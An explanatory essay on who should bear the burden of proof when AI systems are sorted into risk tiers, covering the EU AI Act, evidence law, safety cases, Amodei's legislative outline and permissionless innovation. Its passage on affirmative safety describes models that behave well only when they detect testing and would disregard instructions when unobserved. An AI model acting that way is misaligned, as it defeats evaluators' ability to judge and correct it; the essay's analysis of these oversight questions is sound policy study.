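# Who should bear the burden of proof in classifying AI systems by risk

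## What it means to bear the burden of proof over a risk tier

A risk tier is a legal or company category that determines which duties apply to an AI system. Legislators use tiers to put the strictest duties on the systems most likely to do serious harm, and some AI companies do something similar in their own safety policies. The burden of proof settles which tier applies when evidence is missing or disputed. A law can require the developer to show that a system is low-risk, require the regulator to show that it is high-risk, or divide the burden between them. The choice matters because someone usually has to assign the tier before many people have used the system, when there is little evidence about its effects.

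The European Union's AI Act, which legislators adopted in 2024 and amended in 2026, has four risk levels. The European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025) lists them as prohibited practices, high-risk systems, systems with transparency risks, and systems with minimal or no risk, which the Act does not regulate. Software that reads employees' emotions at work belongs to the first level, unless it serves a medical or safety purpose. An image generator belongs to the third, and its provider has to mark the output as artificial. (In the Act, a "provider" is whoever develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name.) A spam filter belongs to the fourth.

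Most of the duties apply to high-risk systems. The provider of such a system must manage its risks, document how it works, design it so people can oversee it, and make sure it performs accurately. Providers who do all this may sell the system. No provider has yet had to defend a system's risk tier under these duties, which start on 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

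An AI system's risk tier can be hard to settle. For example, a software firm might sell recruiters two tools, a formatter and a ranker. The formatter converts applicants' CVs to a standard format. The ranker compares the same CVs with the job description and ranks applicants by fit. Recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so either tool might belong in the high-risk tier.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, released for comment on 19 May 2026, give examples close to each tool. The Commission considers a tool that scores candidates and produces a "top 5" to be high-risk even if recruiters may override it, because its scores are a primary input to their decision. It considers a tool that recognises the information in CVs and organises it in a searchable database to be exempt, because the tool's function is limited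 and has no material impact on selection. (The draft cites the exemption for preparatory tasks here but describes the tool as performing a narrow procedural task, which is a separate exemption.) Real products will often fall somewhere between the two. For example, the formatter might silently drop sections it cannot parse, or recruiters might read only the first page of results from its database. Someone would then have to collect evidence to establish whether it still has no material impact on hiring.

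### The vocabulary of proof

Lawyers long used "burden of proof" to mean two different things, which the evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore called a "lamentable ambiguity of phrase". The burden of production is the duty to bring forward evidence on a question. The burden of persuasion is the risk of losing if the evidence does not settle the question. In a US employment discrimination suit, once the worker makes out a basic case, the employer must produce some evidence of a lawful reason for its decision, but the burden of persuasion stays with the worker throughout.

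The difference decided the U.S. Supreme Court's *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994). Andrew Ondecko, a coal miner for 31 years, claimed black lung disability benefits. The evidence on the two sides was equally strong, and he won under the Department of Labor's "true doubt" rule, which decided ties in the claimant's favor. The Supreme Court rejected the rule. A federal statute gives the burden of proof to the party who proposes an order, unless another statute provides otherwise, and the Court read "burden of proof" there as the burden of persuasion. A claimant whose evidence only matches the other side's therefore loses, so the medical evidence that had won Ondecko's claim was no longer enough.

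The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be for the party with the burden to succeed. A criminal prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, while a civil claimant usually has to show only that the claim is more likely true than not.

A rebuttable presumption is a conclusion the law draws from a simple fact unless someone proves otherwise. Ondecko's claim also involved one. Under the U.S. Department of Labor's *20 C.F.R. Part 718, Subpart C*, the law presumes that a miner with black lung disease who worked ten years or more in coal mines got it from that work, while a miner with nine years has to bring evidence of the link. No evidence can overturn an irrebuttable presumption. In England and Wales, under the *Children and Young Persons Act 1933*, no child under ten can be guilty of an offence, however clear the proof of what the child did. The black lung rules contain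 an irrebuttable presumption too. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Irrebuttable presumption of total disability or death due to pneumoconiosis*, a chronic dust disease that appears on an X-ray as an opacity larger than one centimetre establishes total disability. A mine operator can dispute the reading of the X-ray, but if the reading stands, the operator cannot dispute the disability.

Rebuttable presumptions vary in strength. The U.S. Code's *Rule 301. Presumptions in Civil Cases Generally* (1975), which governs federal civil cases, provides that a presumption shifts only the burden of production unless a statute or another rule provides otherwise. The opposing party must bring evidence, but the burden of persuasion stays where it was. If a law under which hiring tools are "presumed high-risk" worked this way, the formatter's maker would need only some credible evidence of low risk,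 and the regulator would then have to prove that the risk is high. But the law could also shift the burden of persuasion, in which case the maker would have to prove that the risk is low.

This vocabulary comes from common-law countries such as England and the United States. Prakken and Sartor's *A Logical Analysis of Burdens of Proof* points out that legal systems describe and treat the burden of proof in different ways. The European Commission's *Article 6*, an online text of the AI Act's classification rule, contains none of these terms, so one has to read them into the Act. It makes listed systems high-risk, with an exception for those that pose no significant risk of harm. The European Commission's draft guidelines allow a provider to use the exception "provided that it can demonstrate" that one of four conditions holds. That wording puts the burden on the provider. But the guidelines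 are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading, so for now it is only a fair inference that the provider would lose if the evidence were evenly balanced.

### Four choices in one phrase

Saying that "the developer bears the burden" conflates four choices that a legislature can make separately: what the default tier is, who must provide evidence, how strong the evidence must be, and whether people may sell or use the system while its tier is unsettled.

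The default tier is the tier a system is in until someone proves it belongs in another. If recruitment software starts in the high tier, the formatter's maker has to make a case for moving it down, and the ranker's maker, who has no good case, has to meet the high-tier duties. If it starts in the low tier, neither maker has to do anything about the tier until a regulator notices the product and builds a case for moving it up. The default usually fixes the burden of persuasion too, since whoever wants to move a system out of its default tier loses when the evidence is inconclusive. Some defaults work like irrebuttable presumptions. Under Article 6, a listed system is always high-risk if it profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate such things as their reliability or performance at work. A ranker that scores applicants from their CVs will have trouble avoiding this rule,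 because its maker could contest only whether the tool profiles anyone.

The party that must produce evidence need not be the party that loses when the evidence is inconclusive. A law could place both tools in the low tier by default and make the regulator justify moving either one up, while still requiring the makers to hand over test results, instructions for use and records of what recruiters did with the output. The formatter's maker would have to supply these documents, but its tool would stay in the low tier if they were inconclusive. Without such a duty, the regulator might have to buy the tool and test it from outside. In the EU, a provider that considers a listed system not to be high-risk must document that assessment before sale and give it to the authorities on request. The consolidated text in Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* retains this duty after the 2026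 amendment.

How much the makers must spend on evidence depends on the standard of proof. If a plausible written account is enough, the formatter's maker can describe the tool in a page or two. If low risk has to be more likely than not, the maker might run a few thousand CVs through the tool and check whether some kinds of applicant lose more information than others. If low risk has to be close to certain, the maker may need a field study of how recruiters choose with and without the tool, which could well be too expensive for a small firm. A lax standard is also a problem, because the ranker's maker can write a plausible account too, perhaps one that emphasizes that recruiters can ignore the list.

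How much the default tier matters also depends on the standard of proof. Suppose, as a simplification, that a decision-maker can estimate the probability *p* that a tool is truly high-risk, and let *s* be the standard of proof, between 0.5 and 1. If tools start in the high tier, a maker can move one down only when the probability of low risk, 1 − *p*, exceeds *s*. If they start in the low tier, the regulator can move one up only when *p* exceeds *s*. The starting tier therefore changes the outcome only when *p* is in the range from 1 − *s* to *s*. At *s* = 0.5, that range is the single point *p* = 0.5, while at *s* = 0.9 it runs from 0.1 to 0.9. So under a more-likely-than-not standard, it matters little who bears the burden of persuasion once both sides have brought good evidence, but under a demanding standard it decides most contested cases. A party that bears the burden of production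 and brings no evidence loses before anyone estimates *p*.

Another question is whether a system can be sold before its tier is settled. Under the EU's self-classification system, the provider decides the tier and an authority may check it later, so the formatter can go on sale as soon as its maker has completed the required steps. A stricter interim rule would keep it off the market until an authority agreed with the classification. A middle course would allow sales at once, but only under the high-tier duties. If an inquiry takes a year, the formatter's maker loses a year of revenue under the strict rule, while the lenient rule allows a ranker with a misleading label to be used on applicants throughout that year.

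The interim rule can also determine who bears the burden of persuasion. Under the statute that decided Ondecko's case, the party proposing an order bears that burden unless Congress has provided otherwise. That would be the developer if it needed an agency's permission to sell, and the agency if the product were already on sale and the agency wanted an order to reclassify it.

### Compliance and fault

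Proving the tier is separate from proving compliance with the tier's duties. The ranker's maker may concede that its tool belongs in the high tier and still have to show that the tool is accurate and that recruiters can oversee it. The European Commission limited its draft guidelines to classification and plans other guidance on the duties. The Act also contains a presumption about compliance, under which a high-risk system that conforms to harmonised standards counts as meeting the corresponding requirements. Harmonised standards are technical norms that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. According to the European Parliament's briefing, those bodies had published one such standard, on quality management, by October 2026. The presumption may eventually make compliance easier for the ranker's maker to prove, but it doesn't help the formatter's maker show that the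 formatter belongs in a lower tier.

Proving fault is separate from proving a system's risk tier. An applicant who sues over a rejection has to prove whatever discrimination or negligence law requires about that decision, under the burdens those laws set. A ranker in the high tier may meet every duty and never wrong anyone. If the formatter garbles a CV and its author misses an interview as a result, the author may have a good claim. But the error does not show that the formatter was wrongly placed in the low tier, because classification depends heavily on the intended purpose the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents.

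### Two ways to get the tier wrong

Under-classification means placing a high-risk system in a lower tier. For example, if the ranker's maker markets the tool as a filing aid and nobody objects, applicants go without the testing and oversight that the high tier would have required. Over-classification means placing a low-risk system in a higher tier. If the formatter's maker cannot afford the study needed to move the tool to a lower tier, it must either pay for duties that make nobody much safer or abandon the product.

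Where the burden of proof falls affects which classification mistake is more common. Gaps in the evidence lead to over-classification when systems start in the high tier and to under-classification when they start in the low tier. Better evidence can reduce both mistakes, but moving the burden mostly makes one less common and the other more common. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the consequences of each mistake.

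"Truly" in these definitions refers to the tier that the rule would assign if everyone knew all the facts, which can differ from how dangerous the system is. On the European Commission's draft reading, a listed system that meets one of the exemption conditions and does not profile people may leave the high tier even though some risk remains, and nobody separately assesses how much. Suppose the formatter's maker stores CVs carelessly and thousands leak. The formatter would still be performing a narrow procedural task, so its low tier would still be correct. Legislators could move it up only by changing the definition of the tier, not by changing the burden of proof.

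## The case for making developers prove low risk

The case for putting the burden on developers has five premises: developers create the risk, they know most about their systems, they profit from them, they can test them more cheaply than anyone else, and some of the harms cannot be undone. Advocates conclude that when the evidence is inconclusive, the decision should go against the developer. Most advocates have frontier AI in mind, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, and several of the premises hold better for those models than for recruitment software.

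### Why the developer

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the size of the risk depends heavily on what developers do. Whether someone can use a model to build a biological weapon, for instance, depends on the safeguards its developer installs and how the developer tests them. The risk from hiring tools also depends on employers. A tool that ranks applicants is more dangerous when a recruiter looks only at the first five names than when the recruiter reads every CV, and the developer may not know how its customers use the tool.

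Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that it is more efficient to make developers work out which safety practices are adequate, because developers know more than regulators. Frontier companies employ much of the world's AI expertise, although several governments have set up AI safety institutes to build their own. Developers also learn about a new model before anyone else does. Some of what they know is tacit, so a regulator may not acquire it even if the law requires developers to share information.

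Superior knowledge alone justifies giving developers only the burden of production. The case for giving them the burden of persuasion too depends more on incentives. A developer that wins when the evidence is inconclusive has little reason to run a test that might settle the question against it. If the ranker's maker loses when the evidence is inconclusive, it has a reason to find out whether recruiters really ignore the list.

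The argument from profit is partly that whoever earns the revenue from a product should, in fairness, pay to find out whether it is dangerous. Buhl and colleagues make the more practical argument that frontier developers can afford the cost. Neither argument applies well to a small firm that sells a CV formatter. Profit also gives developers a motive to understate risk, which is a reason to decide close cases against them but also to distrust the evidence they provide.

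Testing is usually cheaper for developers because they already have the system, its training records and the staff who built it. The maker of a CV-ranking tool can change one line in a thousand CVs and rerun them overnight, while a regulator would first have to get access and learn how the tool works. Somebody still has to check the developer's work, though, which reduces the saving. Buhl and colleagues expect regulators to need considerable resources to review each developer's argument individually.

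### Irreversible harm and the precautionary principle

When a flawed ranking system rejects a job applicant, the employer can reconsider or a court can award damages. No comparable remedy exists for human extinction, so advocates invoke the precautionary principle, best known from environmental regulation. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) explain in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that, under this principle, governments should not wait for full scientific certainty before taking preventive measures when an activity could do significant harm and delay might make the consequences irreversible.

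Druzin and colleagues distinguish risks that scientists agree exist, risks that scientists accept as possible without knowing how likely they are, and risks whose existence scientists dispute. They put human extinction through AI in the last group. In a 2022 survey they cite, over a third of researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war, which leaves room for considerable disagreement. They argue that precaution is a general principle of international law and that, together with the right to life, it obliges states to regulate AI despite that disagreement.

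Their conclusion concerns the duties of states and doesn't settle who has to prove what. A state could meet its obligation by testing models at public expense and restricting the ones that fail. But the principle does rule out the defence that regulation must wait until someone proves the danger. Making developers prove low risk goes further, because missing evidence is then enough to keep a system restricted. Advocates also need the arguments about knowledge and incentives to justify that step.

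Some critics think the fears are fanciful. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, complained that SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on catastrophic risks from AI models, would force developers into "speculative fiction about imagined threats of machines run amok". The legislature passed the bill, but the governor vetoed it. Druzin and colleagues quote another criticism, that the precautionary principle threatens to paralyse decision-makers by forbidding "regulation, inaction, and every step in between". A regulator who had to avoid every possible serious harm could not restrict AI either, because restricting it might delay a cure for a disease.

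Confining the principle to irreversible harm helps only partly, because delay can also cause irreversible harm. People can die waiting for a treatment, and Amodei opposes a pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, which could also be hard to reverse.

### Affirmative safety

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes a rule based on this argument. A regulator would name categories of risk and set a maximum acceptable probability for each. A developer of a highly capable model would then have to present evidence that its activities keep each risk below the maximum. The idea comes from industries such as nuclear power, where a reactor's designers must show that the expected frequency of core damage is less than once in 10,000 years. The duty would cover development as well as release, so a developer might have to make part of its case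 before the model exists.

The paper's illustrative thresholds are 1 in 1,000 for an economic shock that society has not prepared for, 1 in 10,000 for misinformation that seriously threatens democratic institutions, and 1 in 100,000 for biological weapons or a widespread loss of control over AI. The paper doesn't specify a time period for these numbers, but the choice would matter a great deal. If the strictest figure applied to each developer each year, ten developers could together run a risk of about 1 in 1,000 over a decade.

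Some evidence would come from a model's outputs, for example when testers try to make it produce something dangerous. But a model might behave well only because it can tell someone is testing it, so Wasil and colleagues also want evidence about its internal workings. They suggest a trial with, say, a hundred models that give identical outputs. An unknown number of them are deceptive, meaning they would disregard their instructions if they inferred that nobody was paying attention. The developer has to identify the deceptive ones from their internals alone. Other evidence could concern how the developer trained the model, or how well the company protects its secrets and prepares for emergencies.

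Under such a rule, a puzzling test result counts against the developer even if the model has never hurt anyone. Wasil and colleagues quote the physicist Richard Feynman on the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. The design did not allow for erosion of the seals on the shuttle's booster rockets, but seals had eroded on earlier flights that returned safely. Feynman argued that those flights did not guarantee later ones would be safe as long as nobody fully understood the erosion.

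The rule covers only highly capable systems that present "societal-scale risks", so someone has to decide that a model belongs in that group before its developer has to prove anything. The definition leaves open who bears the burden of proof on that question. The developer of a borderline model could argue that it presents no such risk and that the procedure therefore does not apply.

### When safety cases suit regulation

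A developer could present its proof as a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Safety cases emerged in sectors such as energy and transport after accidents in the 1960s to 1980s, when critics decided that design rules did not push companies to assess safety comprehensively. They place the burden of persuasion on the developer. Buhl and colleagues describe the method as starting from the assumption that a system is unsafe unless there is a convincing argument that it is safe. In nuclear power, a regulator must approve the safety case before licensing a company to build or run a plant.

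Buhl and colleagues think requiring safety cases works better than setting specific rules when experts cannot say which precautions are sufficient, when rules would be slow to change, and when developers know much more than regulators. It also helps if the product is very risky and if the requirement covers only a few, well-funded developers. They think most of these conditions probably hold for frontier AI, but they call it only "possible" that the technology is very risky, because experts disagree.

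Recruitment software meets fewer of the conditions. Many firms, some of them small, sell it, and a regulator could write specific tests for it, such as a limit on how often a CV formatter drops sections. The reasons for demanding safety cases from frontier developers therefore offer only weak support for demanding one for every tool on the EU's list.

There is also little empirical research on whether safety cases make products safer, as Buhl and colleagues acknowledge. Practitioners mostly consider them effective, while some critics think they create a false sense of assurance.

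### Amodei's proposal

The legislation that Amodei outlined in November 2026 would place some of the burden of proof on developers. He rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposes five principles for a US law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace across the industry.

*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes a proposal that would require developers to complete a risk assessment each time they start training a frontier model or deploy one internally. They would also have to disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or third parties they license, would test the models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. If a model presented "an unacceptable risk to the public", the government could block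 its release, or even internal training and use, but would have to follow a well-defined administrative process.

Developers would therefore carry much of the burden of production. Judging from a short outline, the burden of persuasion seems to stay with the government, since a power to block a model normally means the model may go ahead unless officials find grounds to stop it. Congress could probably shift that burden to developers by turning the same principles into a licensing scheme.

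Other parts of the proposal make proof less important. Evaluators with "roughly employee-like access" would learn much of what only the developer now knows, even if the burden of proof stayed where it is. Amodei also suggests a waiting period before developers may use a much more capable model to improve future ones. It would apply whether or not anyone had shown the model to be dangerous. According to Stanton, Anthropic already waits 14 days after training a model before letting it do such research.

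An earlier draft bill from Anthropic, which leaked in October 2026, would have put a heavier burden on the government. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the Commerce Department would have had to make its case in federal court. The risk had to be foreseeable and imminent, and to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. It also had to involve more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, wrote that the draft arguably made it legally harder to prevent the release of a dangerous model than it already was.

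Anthropic has been fairly consistent about who should produce the evidence. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published in June, would have developers test the most capable models, engage external evaluators and disclose the results. Amodei called for mandatory testing in the same month, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The proof the government would need before it could stop a model has varied more. The administrative process in the November outline looks easier for the government than the court case in the October draft, though much would depend on the standard of proof, which a bill would still have to set.

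### The objection that the rule amounts to a ban

A rule that requires proof of safety prohibits any powerful model that nobody can prove safe. Much of the evidence for this objection comes from the rule's supporters. Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody yet knew how to reliably assure the safety of future systems with more dangerous capabilities. Wasil and colleagues conceded the same year that research on the inner mechanisms of models had not produced findings that could meaningfully strengthen a safety argument.

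Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", but Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Amodei also says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Affirmative safety would reverse that default by requiring the company to stop until it could show that AI can be built safely.

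An advocate can accept the ban. If a developer cannot show that the chance of a catastrophe is below 1 in 100,000, perhaps it should not build the model. Those who want development to continue need a less strict rule. One option is to lower the standard of proof, so that a developer only has to show that low risk is more likely than not.

A low standard of proof can undermine a strict risk threshold, however. Suppose the threshold is 1 in 100,000, and the evidence makes it 60% likely that the risk of catastrophe is below that and 40% likely that it is 1 in 100. The developer has met the standard, but the overall risk is at least 0.4 × 1/100, or 1 in 250, which is 400 times the threshold. A regulator that lowers the standard would also have to consider how high the risk could be if the developer is wrong.

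The burden of proof is easier to meet for weaker models. Buhl and colleagues describe an "inability argument", in which the developer shows that a model could not cause serious harm even if it tried. In their sketch, experts set limits on dangerous capabilities and the developer tests whether the model crosses any of them, leaving a margin for a year of improvements in prompting and tools. The developer doesn't have to show that such a model is trustworthy. Once a model does have a dangerous capability, the developer has to show either that its safeguards work or that the model will not use the capability to do harm, and both are much harder to show than inability.

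Regulators could also set different thresholds for different harms and vary the consequences of missing them. In the illustrative figures from Wasil and colleagues, the acceptable risk of an economic shock is already a hundred times that of a biological attack. Because a safety case covers a stated use, a developer that cannot justify a public release might still justify one to a few vetted customers.

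Buhl and colleagues suggest a gentler first step, in which developers would submit safety cases but the regulator could not penalise them or restrict a release. The regulator could gain enforcement powers later if there were evidence that future models pose serious risk. This avoids a ban but gives up most of the rule, because developers would bear only the burden of production, and somebody else would have to show serious risk before the regulator could do more.

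The remaining reply is to limit the duty to the most capable models, as both papers do. Some legislators want a similar limit for lighter duties. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress whose requirements for audits, incident reports and risk assessments vary with the developer's size. If the burden of proof did amount to a ban, a limit like this would mean that it stopped only a few models, and not the formatter or the ranker. The objection would still apply to those few, because a developer cannot use the inability argument for a model that has dangerous capabilities.

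## The case for making regulators prove high risk

Under the opposite rule, every system starts in the low tier and stays there until a regulator shows that it belongs in a higher one. Supporters argue that a government should have to justify restricting a lawful activity, that most AI systems are harmless, that nobody notices the benefits lost to regulation, and that compliance costs protect large companies from smaller competitors. They usually have ordinary software in mind, and their argument is easier to make for a CV formatter than for a frontier model.

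### Permissionless innovation

Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls the low default "permissionless innovation", meaning that people may try out new technologies and business models without asking officials first. In *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), he says the precautionary principle treats an innovation as "guilty until proven innocent" and argues for the opposite presumption.

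The comparison with criminal trials is loose, since a conviction can put someone in prison while a higher risk tier makes a company test and document a product. But the argument doesn't depend on it, because under US administrative law, whoever proposes an order is already expected to prove the case for it. Andrew Ondecko lost his black lung benefits under that rule.

The Trump administration reasons in much the same way. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommends that Congress create no new federal rulemaking body for AI, and that states not "unduly burden" the use of AI for anything that would be lawful without it. The framework, which came out on 20 March, is not binding (Holland & Knight, 2026). A recruiter may lawfully rank CVs by hand, so on this view the recruiter may also use software to do it. One weakness of this argument is that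 a flaw in a popular ranker harms people who apply to any employer that uses it, whereas a prejudiced recruiter harms people who apply to one employer.

Some legal scholars are also wary of new rules. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), an article in the Harvard Journal on Legislation, grants that legislating for a new technology is sometimes sensible, but says that "more often, the instinct to legislate outruns its justification". Congress may not share that view. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) sees an appetite for heavy-handed AI regulation among its new members, although any bill would have to survive a presidential veto.

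Thierer's claim that most AI is harmless is probably right. He expects most failures to be mundane and hard to foresee, so rules written in advance would cover some harms that never happen and miss others that do. The rules may also stay wrong for a long time. He cites a 2017 Deloitte survey that found agencies had never updated 68% of federal regulations.

But the fact that most AI is harmless is weak evidence about the systems in dispute. The EU's AI Act already leaves spam filters and most other software alone. The default matters for the uses on the Act's high-risk list, such as recruitment, so a supporter of a low-risk default would need evidence that recruitment tools are mostly harmless.

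The argument about lost benefits is harder to test. In *Permissionless Innovation*, Thierer predicts that a precautionary default would bring fewer services, higher prices and slower growth. He argues that developers improve products by trial and error, so a rule that stops them from running trials also prevents improvements. Much of the loss is invisible, like the deaths of patients who were waiting for a drug. If the formatter's maker gives up on the product, nobody counts the applicants whose CVs a small employer would have had time to read with it.

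But harm from AI can be just as invisible. An applicant whom an AI system ranks 300th will probably never find out. There is also no agreed way to estimate how much innovation a rule prevents. In *Between Permission and Protection*, Larouche and Yu (2025) complain that legal scholars have no sound theory of how law and innovation affect each other.

Some supporters add that the losses would help China. Moriarty (2026) reports in *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* that David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, put the American lead at six to nine months. That argument is about frontier models, and it is hard to see how a CV formatter's risk tier could affect the race.

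### Sunstein's critique of precaution

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein rejects the principle's strong form on logical grounds. That form puts the burden of proof on whoever creates a potential risk and requires regulation even if nobody can show that significant harm is likely. Sunstein argues that it "leads in no direction at all". This is the charge of paralysis again, because doing nothing is also risky and the principle therefore forbids that too.

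Suppose a state bans software that ranks CVs until its makers prove it safe. Recruiters go back to skimming CVs by hand, and some of them discriminate. The ban then creates a risk of the harm it was meant to prevent, so a consistent advocate of precaution would have to oppose the ban as well as the software.

Legislators sometimes propose the strong form. Reason's *AI Regulators Are More Likely To Run Amok Than Is AI* quotes a Hawaii bill that endorsed the precautionary principle for AI and described it as shifting the burden of proof to innovators, who would have to show that an innovation does not cause harm. Many tier systems require less. Under the EU's AI Act, the maker of a ranker that stays in the high tier may still sell it after meeting that tier's duties.

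Sunstein's argument also gives only limited support to the low default. If inaction carries risks, so does leaving the ranker alone until a regulator has proof. He shows that a regulator has to consider the risks on both sides, but not which should prevail when the evidence is inconclusive. That depends on which mistake would do more harm. *The Paralyzing Principle*, an earlier article by Sunstein, even allows that the precautionary principle might do some good by drawing attention to neglected problems.

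### The advantage to large firms

Suppose that proving low risk costs $200,000 whatever the size of the company. A firm with revenue of $1 million would spend 20% of it on the proof, while a firm with revenue of $1 billion would spend 0.02%. Requiring companies to prove low risk could therefore drive small competitors out of the market even if their products were safer.

Sacks made this argument against Amodei's November proposal, which he called "regulatory capture". *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes him as saying that large labs can absorb such fixed costs, especially when they sell a single family of models, but the approach "does not work at all" for the many small custom models that businesses use. Several of the largest labs are asking for regulation, which is at least suggestive, but they may also be sincere, and their motives don't settle whether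 the rules are good.

Legislators can reduce the problem by exempting small firms or scaling the duties to size, as the FRONTIER Act would. But small models can be dangerous too. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about models that anyone can download and customise, because a customised version may have few guardrails left.

Light regulation can favour large firms as well. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview and that the companies that had read the rules were the big ones. They gained this advantage through access to officials, even though no developer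 had to prove anything.

### The Benzene decision

The best-known American ruling on who must prove a risk concerns benzene, an ingredient of motor fuels and solvents that causes leukaemia at high concentrations. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) limited benzene in workplace air to 10 parts per million (ppm) in 1971 and cut the limit to 1 ppm in 1978. It had very little evidence that 10 ppm caused leukaemia, but its policy for all carcinogens was to presume that no level was safe unless someone clearly proved otherwise, and to set the lowest limit that industry could feasibly meet. This policy in effect put the burden of persuasion on employers.

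The only study suggesting that benzene exposure below 10 ppm could cause leukaemia came from Dow Chemical. Three workers in a group of 594 had died of leukaemia, against an expected 0.2, and none of the three seemed to have breathed more than 9 ppm. The study did not treat the deaths as proof, because the three had probably worked with other carcinogens and no leukaemia deaths had been found among workers who had breathed far more benzene. An industry witness calculated that the new limit would prevent at most two cancer deaths every six years. OSHA estimated that the limit would require about $266 million in capital spending and reduce exposure for 35,000 workers.

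In *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), five of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices voted against OSHA's new limit. Four of them held that OSHA first had to find a significant risk, and could not avoid this by making industry prove that some level was safe. The fifth, William Rehnquist, thought Congress had unconstitutionally left a basic policy choice to the agency. Only three justices joined the passage that set the standard of proof, under which OSHA had to show that a significant risk at 10 ppm was "at least more likely than not". Their reasoning still affects how OSHA makes rules, according to teaching materials on Open Casebook.

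The three justices did not require OSHA to calculate an exact probability of harm. If a drink of chlorinated water carries a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer, they wrote, the risk is clearly not significant. If regularly inhaling petrol vapour that contains 2% benzene carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of death, a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant. OSHA could decide where to draw the line between the two. It could also rely on assumptions that might overstate the danger, as long as reputable scientists supported them. But it had to make a finding about benzene at 10 ppm, and could not rely on a general presumption about carcinogens instead.

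A similar rule for recruitment software would let a regulator move a CV ranker to a higher risk class if tests showed that it marked down women's CVs. The regulator wouldn't have to wait until a woman proved that she had lost a job. But the regulator couldn't move every ranker up just because hiring tools sometimes discriminate.

OSHA had warned that such a burden would leave it unable to act until workers died. Justice Thurgood Marshall agreed in his dissent. He wrote that scientists often cannot measure the size of a risk and that the plurality's approach would place the burden of that uncertainty "squarely on the shoulders of the American worker".

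Later events partly support him. In 1985 OSHA considered the dust in cottonseed oil mills. Every medical expert agreed that the dust had some biological activity like that of the dust in cotton textile mills, but OSHA found "not sufficient evidence of significant risk", according to a Justice Department brief. The experts had unanimously recommended medical surveillance of the workers, partly to collect the missing evidence. A steelworkers' union was still petitioning the courts about benzene in 1986. In *In re United Steelworkers of America*, the D.C. Circuit called it "undisputed" that benzene poses significant health risks. OSHA adopted the 1 ppm limit again in 1987.

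Defenders of the Benzene decision can point to rules that OSHA managed to justify. A year later, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the agency's cotton dust standard for textile mills. OSHA's *Occupational Exposure to 1,3-Butadiene* (1996) used animal and human data to cut the limit for another industrial chemical from 1,000 ppm to 1 ppm. These cases show that an agency with good data can meet the burden. They are less reassuring about an agency without data, and workers could legally breathe up to 1,000 ppm of butadiene until OSHA made its case.

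The plurality's own answer was that OSHA could require employers to measure exposure and pay for medical tests even below the limit, then use the results to tighten it. The equivalent for AI would be requiring companies to give the regulator test results and access to the model. US regulators often lack both. A 2026 presidential order makes it voluntary for companies to share powerful models before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The US chemicals law long had a similar gap, because regulators needed some evidence of risk before they could demand tests.

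### Liability instead of tiers

Supporters of the low default usually still want victims to have a remedy. Thierer lists tort and contract claims, class actions, product recalls and consumer protection law, and thinks remedies after harm are generally better than restrictions before it. A court hearing such a claim can look at what a system did, so nobody has to predict its risk tier.

In *The risks of risk-based AI regulation*, Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023) proposed liability as an alternative to the EU's risk tiers while legislators were still negotiating the AI Act. They fear that firms will game rules set in advance, and would rather penalise harmful outcomes. Who is liable would depend on where the problem came from and whether the system is continually updated.

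Their simplest example is a camera that reads number plates at a car park. If the country changes the design of its plates, the developer must update the system. If a driver gets in with a fake plate, the car park's operator bears the loss, because it should have guarded against it. For a chatbot that keeps learning from its users, the developer and the company that deploys it would be jointly liable, because both can protect it from people who feed it bad data. By the same logic, if applicants learned to fool a continually updated ranker by hiding the job description in their CVs, its maker and the employer would share the liability.

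Kretschmer and colleagues would replace the high-risk tier with a joint duty to correct unlawful results quickly, which developers could not pass on to their customers by contract. This would not remove the burden of proof, because developers could escape liability only if they had disclosed enough about their data and training, which is close to a burden of production. They also warn that too much liability for developers would favour large firms, which can bear the legal risk more easily. The incumbency argument therefore also applies to their proposal.

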